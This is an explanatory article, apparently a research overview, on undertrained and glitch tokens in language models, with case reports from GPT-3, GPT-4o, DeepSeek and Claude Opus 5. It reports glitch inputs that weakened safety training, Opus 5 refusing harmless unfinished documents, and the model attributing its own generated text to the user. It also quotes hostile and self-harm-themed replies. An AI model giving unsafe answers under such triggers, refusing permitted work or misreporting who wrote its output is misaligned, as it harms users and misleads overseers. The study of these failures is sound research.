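# Undertrained regions of language models: how they are found and how models behave in them

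## What an undertrained region is and how it arises

An undertrained region of a language model is a set of inputs, or of states inside the network, that occurred rarely or never during training. Such regions arise because a model learns its behaviour from training data in which some inputs occur billions of times and others a handful of times or not at all. The best-known cases are single vocabulary entries such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that GPT-3 could not repeat, but whole kinds of prompt can be undertrained too. Nobody decided how a model should behave in these regions, and ordinary tests rarely cover them, so AI safety researchers want to know whether models behave there in ways a developer would not accept.

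### Tokens, vectors and the two phases of training

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A token is a word, part of a word or a short run of bytes. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens.

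The model stores two learned vectors (long lists of numbers) for each entry. The embedding is the vector that enters the network when the token occurs in the input. The unembedding does its work at the other end. From the text so far the network computes a vector h, and the score of token i as the next token is the dot product of h with that token's unembedding uᵢ. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

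p(i) = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Some models use a single table of vectors for both jobs.

Pre-training adjusts these vectors, and all the other weights of the network, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in a large body of text. A token's embedding is used only when the token occurs in the input. If the token never occurs, the network has no examples from which to learn what the embedding stands for. The token's unembedding still changes, because the sum includes every entry, but training can only push it toward making the token less likely.

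Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and does not answer as an assistant. In post-training, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, and then usually reward better answers over worse ones. This teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Post-training uses far less text than pre-training, so it covers far fewer possible inputs.

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

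Most current models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The procedure starts from the smallest units, counts every pair of adjacent units in a corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose. Older units stay in the vocabulary after each merge.

Suppose a tokenizer corpus has fifteen words: "the" eight times, "thy" once, "mix" once, and "qix", the name of a busy forum user, five times. The starting units are the eight letters e, h, i, m, q, t, x and y, so a vocabulary limit of twelve entries allows four merges.

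1. "t" and "h" are neighbours nine times, more than any other pair, so "th" becomes an entry.
2. "th" and "e" are now neighbours eight times, which gives "the".
3. "i" and "x" are neighbours six times, which gives "ix".
4. "q" and "ix" are neighbours five times, which gives "qix".

Now suppose the developers train the model itself on another, larger corpus, with 900 copies of "the", 60 of "mix", 30 of "exit" and 10 of "hey". The tokenizer applies its four merges in the order it learned them. It turns "mix" into "m" and "ix". It leaves "exit" and "hey" as single letters because they contain none of the learned pairs.

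| Entry | Uses in the tokenizer's corpus | Uses in the model's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| the | 8 | 900 |
| m | 1 | 60 |
| ix | 1 | 60 |
| e | 0 | 40 |
| i, t, x | 0 each | 30 each |
| y | 1 | 10 |
| h | 0 | 10 |
| th | 1 | 0 |
| qix | 5 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 0 |

Three of the twelve entries never occur in the model's training. "Qix" is absent because the forum user does not appear in the second corpus. "Th" was an intermediate step in building "the", which now absorbs nearly every occurrence of it, and "q" was used only to build "qix". If someone later types "qix", the model receives a token that never appeared in its training. The same happens with the ordinary old word "thy", which is split into "th" and "y", and the person typing cannot see that anything is unusual.

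### Where undertrained tokens come from

The most common cause, and the one behind the "qix" example, is that the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes the odd tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to this mismatch. Those tokens were frequent enough in the tokenizer's text to enter the vocabulary, but too rare in the model's text to acquire useful embeddings. Developers widen the gap when they filter the model's corpus after building the tokenizer, because the strings they remove stay in the vocabulary. They also widen it when they reuse an existing tokenizer, which *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) points out many projects do by default.

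*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives figures that show the effect of borrowing a tokenizer. It ranked each model's vocabulary by a measurement on the model's weights and took roughly the 2% of tokens most likely to be undertrained as candidates. A candidate was confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% even in prompts built to make the model repeat it. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed tokens out of 993 candidates. OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of borrowing, but the results for GPT-2's tokenizer are similar, with 67 confirmed tokens in the largest GPT-2 and 200 in GPT-J, an independent model that borrowed it.

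It is less certain how much of the mismatch comes from deliberate filtering. According to a blog post, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, most of GPT-2's odd tokens trace back to identifiable web text, and it is unlikely that most of them were left out of training.

A tokenizer can also pick up strings from a single file. Land and Bartolo traced several long entries in StarCoder2, a model for program code, to one document that repeats a run-together "Lorem ipsum" placeholder to illustrate long variable names in Java. The placeholder misspells "ipsum" as "ipum", so hardly any other project could use the tokens. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, explain why such entries occur in groups. A merged token can occur in no more code repositories than either of its parts, so once a fragment exists in only one project, every token BPE builds from it is also limited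 to that project. In a tokenizer they trained themselves, entries peculiar to one PHP project appeared within the first 5,000 merges, so the problem starts well before the end of the vocabulary. Because rare entries can be traced to particular sources, they can also reveal whether a given dataset was in the tokenizer's training text (*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, 2026).

Fragments like "th" are a separate source of undertrained tokens, and they appear even when the tokenizer's training corpus matches the model's. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) give "includ", "delet" and "tremend" as examples from the tokenizer of the Qwen models. For each entry they compute R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂), where F₁ is how often the token appears in the final tokenization and F₂ is how often it is merged into a longer token. In the toy corpus "th" scores 1/9. Useful pieces such as "re" also have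 a low R, so Sun and colleagues additionally require that the token's neighbours on at least one side be predictable, as they are for "includ", which almost always precedes "e", "ing" or a few other endings. By this test about 10% of entries in some widely used tokenizers are leftover fragments. These rarely appear in text, and mostly by accident. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports 13 occurrences of "practition" in a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, against 9,942 of "practitioner", and most of the 13 are misspellings or words broken across lines.

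Another group of tokens consists of bytes that do not form readable text. Computers store most text in UTF-8, an encoding that uses one to four bytes per character, and many tokenizers merge bytes without regard to where characters begin and end. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) gives a Sanskrit example in which the first letter is encoded as the three bytes E0 A4 85 and the tokenizer splits it after the second byte, so the first token is an incomplete letter. Some bytes, including F5 to FF, never occur in valid UTF-8, but a tokenizer that starts from all 256 bytes still has tokens for them. Land and Bartolo use these as reliable examples of untrained tokens.

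Developers also deliberately create empty entries as numbered placeholders, so that they can later add control markers, such as those for tool use, without changing the tokenizer. The Jamba model has 1,542 untrained entries of this kind. Other empty entries result from mistakes. For example, Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 emoji entries in Cohere's Command R models that no input text could produce. Conversely, markers that should be untrained sometimes appear in the training data, probably because code and tutorials about language models print them as plain text.

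### Undertrained tokens and glitch tokens

"Undertrained token" describes a cause, that the entry occurred rarely or never in training, while "glitch token" describes a symptom, that the model misbehaves when given the entry. Much of the literature uses the terms interchangeably, which is a mistake because they can give very different counts. Land and Bartolo look for the cause, confirm it with a strict test, and find that severely undertrained tokens make up around 0.1 to 1% of a typical vocabulary. Tang and colleagues call a token a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and they find that 11.86 to 19.50% of tokens qualify.

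The definition accounts for a good part of this gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, 22,026 tokens fail at least one of the three tests, but only 11,733 fail the repetition test. Between 15% and 29% of each model's glitch tokens fail only the counting test. Tang and colleagues reply that most of every vocabulary passes the counting test, so a failure reflects something about the particular token. That is fair, but the cause need not be rarity in training. Failures also depend on how well the model spells. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has the same vocabulary but 15,878 glitch tokens, about 6,000 fewer than the 8B version.

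Rare tokens can also behave normally. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that GPT-2 glitched on "ortunately", which occurred 14 times in the re-created training data, but handled "volunte", which occurred 34 times. These counts are small and come from a copy of the real data, so they cannot establish a threshold, but they suggest that a few dozen examples may be enough. A marker that occurs only at the start of an input is well trained as an input but untrained as an output, so it will fail a repetition test even if the model reads it correctly. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* attributes ethically troubling clusters of words in a small Qwen model to text that was too common in training, rather than too rare.

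### From single tokens to combinations, prompts and features

Single tokens are the easiest undertrained regions to study because the vocabulary is a finite list. Combinations of tokens are harder to study because there are so many of them. A vocabulary of 128,256 entries allows 16 billion pairs and about 3 × 10²⁰ sequences of four tokens, so nearly every long input is new to the model as a sequence. This usually does no harm because language models generalise well to new sequences, so the interesting cases are those where generalisation fails.

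A model can glitch even on text that contains no undertrained tokens. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* by joining tokens that end in the middle of a character to tokens that supply the missing bytes. They used only the better-trained half of each vocabulary and chose pairs that mix two writing systems and so almost certainly never occurred in training. Llama 3.1 failed to repeat 48 of 100 such pairs under any of four prompts, but failed on none of 100 comparison pairs made of complete tokens. Across five models, the failure rate ranged from 33% to 77%. When Jang and colleagues split the same text at character boundaries, which the tokenizer itself would never do with this text, Llama's failure rate fell from 48% to 5%, though Command R did not improve. They suggest that a token holding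 part of a character means little by itself and depends on familiar neighbouring tokens.

A second set of experiments shows that novelty alone is a poor predictor of failure. A tokenizer normally splits a text in one way, called the canonical tokenization, but many other splits decode to the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three post-trained models on random splits that were absent from their training. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%.

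A prompt can also be of a kind that was rare in training even though its words and their combinations are common. Examples might include a conversation several hundred turns long or a dangerous request buried in the output of a software tool. There is no list of kinds of prompt to work through, and deciding where one kind ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement.

A model can also be undertrained on its own internal features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to represent one concept. Researchers look for features with sparse autoencoders, which break the activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. If a feature was rarely active during training, the later layers had little chance to learn how to process it.

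### Rare in pre-training or rare in post-training

For anything larger than a token, it matters whether pre-training or post-training had too few examples. The toy entry "qix" is missing from both, so the model hasn't learned what it means. By contrast, a base model may have been trained on millions of pages of server logs, forum quarrels and old court records and continue them fluently, while post-training contains few or no examples of how an assistant should behave when a conversation looks like one of these. The model can then interpret the input well but has had little training in how to act on it. Conversely, the markers that separate the turns of a chat can be absent from pre-training but occur in every post-training example.

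A model will probably give a poor answer to an input it does not understand. If it understands the input but its assistant training did not cover that kind of input, it could give a competent answer that this training did not shape, and a harmful answer is worse when it is competent.

How far post-training generalizes beyond its own examples therefore has to be tested, and one result from Zheng and colleagues is encouraging. They gave base models and post-trained models prompts split into single characters. The base models often understood the request but wrote gibberish. One, asked for a recipe, replied that it was "glade tio hear" about the guests. Post-trained models answered fluently, and most of the improvement came from the first stage of post-training, which uses requests paired with answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model treat the odd split as bad spelling.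 The base model imitates the spelling, while the post-trained model has learned that its answer is a separate turn and need not match. In this case, post-training carried over to inputs it had never included. But the study measured fluency and accuracy, and training to refuse requests might not carry over in the same way.

### Three things a model might do there

A model in an undertrained region may simply fail, by misreading a word, repeating itself or producing nonsense. It may instead lose its safety training but keep its abilities, and help with a request that it would normally refuse. Or it may act coherently towards a goal that neither its developers nor its user gave it. The first outcome is ordinary unreliability, but the other two would be unaligned behaviour, which a developer who tests only common inputs could miss.

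These outcomes are hard to tell apart. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model and got unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. When they replaced the glitch tokens with better-trained tokens that decode to the same text, the share fell to 6.1%. The difference may be due to a loss of safety training, or the model may have misread part of the request and so failed to recognise it as harmful, which would be plain failure with a dangerous result. Evidence for the third outcome would have to be stronger. The behaviour would need to be coherent, recur across unrelated prompts, and have no explanation in either the request or imitation of pre-training text.

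## Case reports from released models

People have mostly found undertrained regions by accident, when a released model gave a bizarre answer to a harmless request. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*) found the first case to attract wide attention while developing a way to generate prompts that lead a model to a chosen output and studying how embeddings are arranged in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

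Rumbelow and Watkins used k-means clustering to sort token embeddings into a fixed number of groups, each gathered around its average position, or centroid. Many of the groups held words with related meanings. To label each group, they used the token nearest its centroid. Over many runs, they kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which had nothing to do with the words in the group.

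In GPT-J, these tokens lie close to the centroid of the 50,257-token vocabulary. The average token is about 1.003 units from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 units from it. The smallest GPT-2 model shows the same pattern, but in the largest these tokens are among the farthest from the centroid. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) suggest in a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, that the embeddings of these tokens stayed near their random initial values, and that those values differed between the models.

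### What the GPT-3 models did

Web searches turned up little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT, which told them that " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the word "distribute". They then turned to davinci-instruct-beta, an early GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and asked it in twelve slightly different wordings to repeat each token. It rarely did. Its answers included these:

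| Kind of answer | Token in the request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | several | "I can't hear you." |
| An unrelated word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| An invented spelling | " strutConnector" | "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" |
| An insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| A joke, or something like one | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |

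A comparison in the follow-up post suggests that the models struggle with the odd tokens in particular, rather than with strange strings in general. Rumbelow and Watkins showed each model three examples of a string and its copy, then gave it a new string to copy. GPT-J copied only 17 of 85 odd tokens, but all of 100 random English words and all of 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. The nonsense strings were new to the model too, but a tokenizer breaks such strings into short, familiar pieces. The largest GPT-2 copied 43 of the 85 odd tokens, although it is a much smaller model than GPT-J.

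To count such tokens, the two prompted davinci-instruct-beta with every entry in the vocabulary, then gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 tokens. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused", though they say the line between the groups is fuzzy. Most of the confused ones were pieces of familiar words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

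Many of the odd tokens also produced different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At zero the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same text. But " guiActiveUn", for instance, produced "You are a banana" and "You are not a robot" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that rounding errors are responsible. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding can differ slightly from run to run. If the two best candidates have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the model takes, and the text after it changes too. With an ordinary prompt, one candidate usually leads by a wide margin. If they are right, the variation means that no continuation scored clearly higher than the others, which fits a token the model has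 learned little about.

Many of the strings look like text that was not written for people to read, such as backend data from online shops, logs from computer games and lists of Reddit users. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one post at a time. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the models' training text may be part of the explanation.

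Post-training seems to have changed these reactions little. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", text-davinci-002 reliably turned it into "disperse", and code-davinci-002 often gave both words. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* uses such reactions to match several of OpenAI's instruction-following models to the base models they came from. The reactions would survive post-training if its text contained the tokens no more often than pre-training text did, because the models would then have no examples from which to learn the tokens.

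### " petertodd"

The token " petertodd" (with a leading space), a Bitcoin developer's username, looked more sinister than the others on the 2023 list. When Watkins added the word "immediately" to his usual request, davinci-instruct-beta spelled out, letter by letter, "nothing is fair in this world of madness". He got nothing remarkable from the same wording with any other glitch token.

*The ' petertodd' phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) followed this up with large batches of prompts, typically 250 completions each. Asked for poems about " petertodd", davinci-instruct-beta mostly wrote about decay, tyranny and the end of the world, with far fewer tender or cheerful poems. The original davinci base model also often wrote unpleasant stories about " petertodd" and various animals. The pattern recurred across several kinds of prompt, and neither the developers nor the user had asked for it, so it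 might look like a model pursuing something of its own.

A simpler explanation is that davinci-instruct-beta may treat " petertodd" as a word like "tyrant", for which a grim poem is a normal response. When asked casually what the deal was with " petertodd", it often answered as if the question had been about "antagonist", "tyrant", "nihilist" or "neoliberalism". Other models treated the token differently. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 for a poem about it 2,000 times, 1,042 of the poems mentioned "Leilan", a character from the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons, and only 12 mentioned " petertodd". These poems praised courage, wisdom and beauty. "Leilan" is itself a glitch token, which another researcher traced to garbled text from the game in the public part of the corpus used to build the tokenizer.

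Watkins argues that machine learning theory might explain why the token causes erratic behaviour, but not why it causes this particular kind. He is right that this is still unexplained. But the completions he describes share only a mood, which changes from one model to the next, and none is directed at anything beyond the end of its own poem or story.

### GPT-4 and " davidjl"

On about 14 February 2023, ChatGPT began to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" correctly. Many people, including Watkins, assumed that OpenAI had patched it, but in *' petertodd''s last stand* (2024) Watkins concluded that OpenAI had more likely just moved ChatGPT to a newer vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. *SmartyHeaderCode* (Yedidia, 2023) shows that this would be enough, because the new tokenizer splits the name into five common pieces: " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp".

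The new vocabulary had its own glitch tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI had the embeddings, so Yedidia could not repeat the clustering. Late entries in a BPE vocabulary tend to be long and rare, so he instead tested entries 98,000 to 99,999, keeping only those that contained just letters and spaces. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had serious trouble repeating three of them: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl".

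The token " davidjl" was also on the 2023 list for the old vocabulary. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, records GPT-4 reading it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", and suggests that it comes from davidjl123, a user with 163,477 posts on r/counting. GPT-4 can write the name if the user supplies it in pieces, so the problem is in reading the token. It is unknown why this username got into a second vocabulary when most of the others did not.

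Fell (2023), in *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 "Unspeakable" Glitch Tokens*, searched vocabulary entries 70,000 to 97,999 by asking ChatGPT to repeat lists of 200 tokens, and found about 50 that it could not reliably repeat. Most led to blank or truncated answers, probably because the model produced the end-of-message marker instead of the token. Others seemed to have no fixed meaning. " ForCanBeConverted" produced ten different answers in ten runs at temperature zero, so the variation that Rumbelow and Watkins saw was not limited to GPT-3. Fell also found " guiActive", another token from the old list.

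Yedidia suspected that single tokens were only the easiest very unlikely inputs to find. He built a string from GPT-2's least likely next tokens, leaving out the known glitch tokens. GPT-2 failed to repeat it, although it copied a longer string of random letters without error. His few attempts with GPT-4 had little success, but he speculated that within a year the strangest behaviour people could get from GPT-4 would come from strings much longer than one token.

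### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a still larger vocabulary with GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and within days Chinese speakers noticed problems with its Chinese tokens. MIT Technology Review reported in *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) that only three of the 100 longest Chinese tokens were phrases that people use in everyday conversation. The rest came from gambling and pornography, including the longest, which means "free Japanese porn video to watch".

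A later study by researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group, *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), defined such tokens more carefully and trained a detector to find them in the vocabularies of GPT and 23 other models. GPT's vocabulary was the most polluted, and several later OpenAI models share it, including o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. The preprint reports that more than 40% of GPT's Chinese tokens longer than two characters concern pornography or online gambling, while the conference version puts the share at more than 23%. Either figure is remarkable, but they differ too much for the exact share to be relied on.

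It is less clear what the tokens reveal about the model's training. The same study estimates from the position of one token, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, that about 0.5% of the pages in GPT-4o's training data relate to her. But a token's position in the vocabulary reflects how common it was in the text used to build the tokenizer, not necessarily in the model's training data. The tokens would be undertrained if OpenAI filtered out the spam after building the tokenizer; otherwise they would be unpleasant but well learned. A later analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss weights, with tests on GPT-5, gives more direct evidence.

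MIT Technology Review reported that when users included the tokens in prompts, they got completely unrelated answers and, in rare cases, answers that OpenAI's rules forbid. The unrelated answers suggest that at least some of the tokens are undertrained. The forbidden answers are the first hint in this history that such tokens might weaken safety training, but the article gives no rate for them and no comparison with the same requests written normally.

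### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* lists, under 25 January 2025, a search of DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary by a contributor called henry. He took the 128,000 entries and removed those with non-standard characters, including nearly all the Chinese, which left 70,698. He asked the model twice to repeat each one, with slightly different formatting, and sorted the failures by hand. One person could test most of a vocabulary because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charges little for access to its models and at the time did not limit the number of requests.

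Many of the tokens that failed were word fragments, as in GPT-3. Others had a rough meaning to the model but no exact one. When given "everydaycalculation", apparently the name of a website, the model output the names of other sites and tools for school mathematics. A large group came from Cebuano and other Filipino languages. V3 treated "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", as something to do with temperature, and henry guesses that the word appeared in its training data mainly in climate descriptions from the Cebuano Wikipedia. In these cases the model seems to have learned what kind of text a token belongs to without learning the token itself, which is what a small number of examples from a single source would produce.

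DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek-V3 with further training to reason step by step before it answers, and the glitch tokens carried over to it. When a message consisted only of one of these tokens, R1 often began solving a specific math problem that was not in the message. Sometimes it treated a glitch token as the marker that ends its reasoning, and the rest of its output became confused.

The search also revealed a failure other than misread words. When henry filled the input with many copies of the markers that DeepSeek uses to format conversations, the model stopped behaving like a chatbot and continued text like a base model. It also tended to repeat itself endlessly. He later got the same result from shorter prompts made of ordinary glitch tokens.

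### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished prompt

In July 2026 the same kind of change occurred without unusual tokens. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July (Willison, 2026). Three days later, users of X began to share odd replies to messages that contained a dividing line of dashes. The replies read as if the model were finishing someone else's sentence. Dashes are among the most common strings on the web, so undertrained tokens cannot be the cause.

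The next day, a hobbyist measured the effect with 649 calls to the model on Amazon's Bedrock service and another 720 on Anthropic's own interface for developers. He reported the results in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026), on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things. Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and he dropped two of the findings because of a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He published the raw responses, so others can check the counts.

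The basic test was a message of three dashes, "---", and nothing else. Opus 5 often replied with a whole document, such as a short story, a technical specification or an invented interview, when a sensible reply would have been that the message seemed to be empty. Ten identical calls returned between 17 and 4,867 output tokens. In 72 calls over about fifteen inputs, not every meaningless message had this effect. Replies averaged 1,849 output tokens for "##" and 1,326 for "---", but 96 for two dashes, where the model mostly noted politely that the message looked empty.

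The results only loosely fit the blog's explanation that the trigger is Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text in which "##" opens a heading and "---" draws a line across the page. In Markdown, "***" draws the same line as "---", yet it averaged 254 tokens, hardly more than some inputs that the blog counts as harmless. The Markdown signs that open a quotation or a numbered list had no effect. Because the sweep made only about five calls per input and the output varied so much, its results can show which triggers are strongest but not the rule behind them.

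Some replies began in the middle of a word, so a second, more convincing experiment tested whether hidden text was leaking from Anthropic's servers. The blogger sent the start of a web page's header, ending in "layout: post". Several replies began with "_id" or "_title", which turn the user's last word into "post_id" and "post_title". A leaked template could not have fitted the user's own characters, so the model must have been continuing the message. But when he sent ordinary prose that stopped in mid-word, all 12 replies pointed out that the message had been cut off.

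Opus 5's response to "---" depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The counts on Anthropic's interface were as follows.

| Set-up | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| No system prompt, with adaptive thinking | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", thinking off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", with adaptive thinking | 1 of 12 |
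| A line stating that Claude is chatting with a user through a messaging interface | 0 of 24 |

"Adaptive thinking" lets the model reason before it replies. Neither this setting nor a bare statement that the model is an assistant helped on its own, but the two together nearly removed the effect. A description of the conversation removed it in all 24 calls. If the model still produced documents at a true rate of p with such a description, the chance of seeing none in 24 calls would be (1 − p)²⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 12%. The fix clearly works, but 24 calls are too few to show that it always works. The result also means that most users of finished products would never have met this form of the problem, because developers nearly always supply a system prompt.

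A second trigger, the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else, did reach ordinary users. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum user reports that he first thought the replies were other people's leaked prompts, but later decided that the model was generating the rest of his own message. Wordings such as "see the math proof below" produced proofs, though poor ones. The trick also seemed to work on the previous model, Opus 4.8. When asked afterwards why it had written the text, the model consistently answered that the user had written it.

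The longest first-hand account is *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026). Luke Nicholls, a researcher who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, collected several hundred replies to such prompts. He had Claude's memory feature switched on, which adds notes from earlier conversations to the input. The replies he describes include a biography of his late father, a rejection letter for a study he never ran, and messages in which a character with his name develops psychosis. He thinks it very unlikely that these were other users' data, because they contained details about him and because even the supposed user messages had Claude's stylistic habits, such as using "genuinely" and "load-bearing".

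### Thin coverage or confused speakers

The explanation most relevant to undertrained regions is that Opus 5's post-training contained few messages that consist only of a divider or a pointer to missing text, and few conversations without a system prompt. Given such input, the model would fall back on its pre-training and continue the text. This is an inference, since nobody outside Anthropic knows what the post-training data contained and Nicholls found no public comment from the company. He could no longer trigger the behaviour reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August, possibly because Anthropic changed something.

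The model handled a message of two dashes well, though such a message is unlikely to be much more common in training than a message of three. Rarity alone therefore does not predict which inputs fail. Failure seems to depend on whether the rare input resembles something that appeared often in training in another setting, such as the top of a document.

Unlike the output of a true base model, the replies also kept Claude's style, and many dealt with topics Anthropic would be expected to cover in post-training. One commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* got mostly scenes of mental illness, flattery and attempted manipulation, and concluded that the model was drawing on a stage of safety training. Another replied that people are more likely to post such scenes than cooking recipes. If the first commenter is right, the replies drew on material that post-training covered heavily, and only the situation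 that triggered them was rare.

The competing explanation is that Opus 5 lost track of who was speaking. One of the first people to post about the glitch on X guessed that the model treated the user's turn as unfinished, and a commenter on the forum called it a problem of role perception. The strongest evidence comes from two runs in the blogger's data where the same mistake happened in reverse. In one, the model wrote a message from an imaginary user about making mooncakes for a grandmother and broke off mid-sentence. It then reasoned about the message as if a real user had sent it, and gave advice on the dough. Thin training coverage of dividers does not explain this, because by then the input was the model's own fluent text. Confusion over speakers also explains why the model later attributed its replies to the user.

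The two accounts are compatible, since a model could confuse the speakers because its post-training seldom included messages without a clear end. But they suggest different remedies, which only someone able to retrain the model could test. If the problem is coverage, training on examples of empty and unfinished messages should fix it. If the model is generally weak at telling its own text from the user's, those examples would remove this trigger but leave others in place.

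### Whether the glitch weakens safety training

People who studied the Opus 5 glitch disagree about how dangerous it is. The blogger says it is not a jailbreak (a way to make a model ignore its safety training) and cites two replies as evidence. In one, the model used a long dialogue to argue that removing a model's constraints does not free it. In the other, he inserted an instruction that the model was "Sydney" and had a hidden shadow self, and the model denied it. Both replies are only statements about safety, and he does not report testing the model with harmful requests in this state.

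A commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* takes the opposite view, saying that people can use the glitch to make the model act against its guardrails and that Anthropic needs to fix it. The commenter gives no example.

Nicholls, who has more material, takes a position between them. In some replies, the model wrote as if it were a user trying to talk Claude into harmful acts, such as giving a poison recipe. The text usually ended with the request, and where Claude then appeared as itself, it never complied. But Nicholls disputes the blogger's conclusion that the safety training was intact, because the model also wrote things it would normally avoid. One reply narrated an overdose in Nicholls's voice, then halfway through switched to the model's own voice and begged him to call for help. Such a reply could harm someone in a bad state of mind even if it contained no forbidden information.

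Several replies in Claude's voice sounded hostile. One promised to burn Anthropic to the ground, then ended by disowning the passage. Nicholls reasonably does not read these replies as the model's true aims, because they contradict each other and a true aim would stay consistent across attempts. Given the same opening, one reply declared that the model was conscious and another that it had no inner life at all. Even a repeated theme would not be enough to show an aim. The stem "cartograph" appeared in the first line of 8.75% of 160 early replies, which nobody takes as evidence that the model planned to make maps.

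The blogger's data also contain the opposite safety failure, unnecessary refusals. Of his 720 calls to Anthropic's interface, 10.7% ended in a refusal that withheld the text, almost always after a harmless unfinished document. The title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" led to a refusal in 12 of 12 calls. Without the number, or with a blacksmith in place of the cartographer, there were no refusals in 12 calls. Whatever part of the system produces these refusals also behaved erratically on inputs that its designers had probably not considered.

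None of these people compared responses to the same harmful requests with and without the trigger, which is how later studies measure unsafe-output rates. There is still some reason for worry, because the glitch was easiest to produce on the bare developer interface, where Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests less well than it did with the claude.ai system prompt.

### How far case reports can be trusted

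Most of these case reports are enough to prove that a behaviour exists. Yedidia and Fell both followed up on the original discovery, and each found glitch tokens in GPT-3.5. The response to "---" occurred on two separate services.

Case reports are a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs, because people share striking results. The forum user who posted "see the below" says he linked his most shocking results, not a representative sample. Success in repeating the trick also varied widely. One person succeeded about 70% of the time with a certain wording, and another failed in more than 30 attempts on claude.ai but succeeded through the developer interface. Someone who compared accounts on the same subscription concluded that some could not produce the behaviour at all.

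Even a result that seems fixed can change. In early 2023, davinci-instruct-beta responded to requests to repeat "?????-?????-" with the same crude insult every time, and Watkins concluded that it could not produce the string. When he tried again in late 2023, the model gave the insult in about 3% of runs and repeated the string correctly in the rest, although OpenAI had announced no change. OpenAI withdrew all the GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, so nobody can rerun those prompts.

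Causes are even harder to establish from outside. In February 2023, even the discoverers mistook a change they watched happen for a patch. Outsiders have neither the weights nor the training data for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Opus 5, so they cannot check whether a given input was rare in training. GPT-2, GPT-J and DeepSeek-V3 have public weights, so outsiders can examine a suspicious token's vectors directly.

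## Finding gaps by inspecting the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can inspect them for signs of tokens that never occurred in training, without prompting the model. Training tends to shrink the embeddings of these tokens (the vectors by which they enter the network) towards zero. It also tends to move their unembeddings (the vectors that score them as outputs) in the same direction as one another.

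### Why unused embeddings shrink

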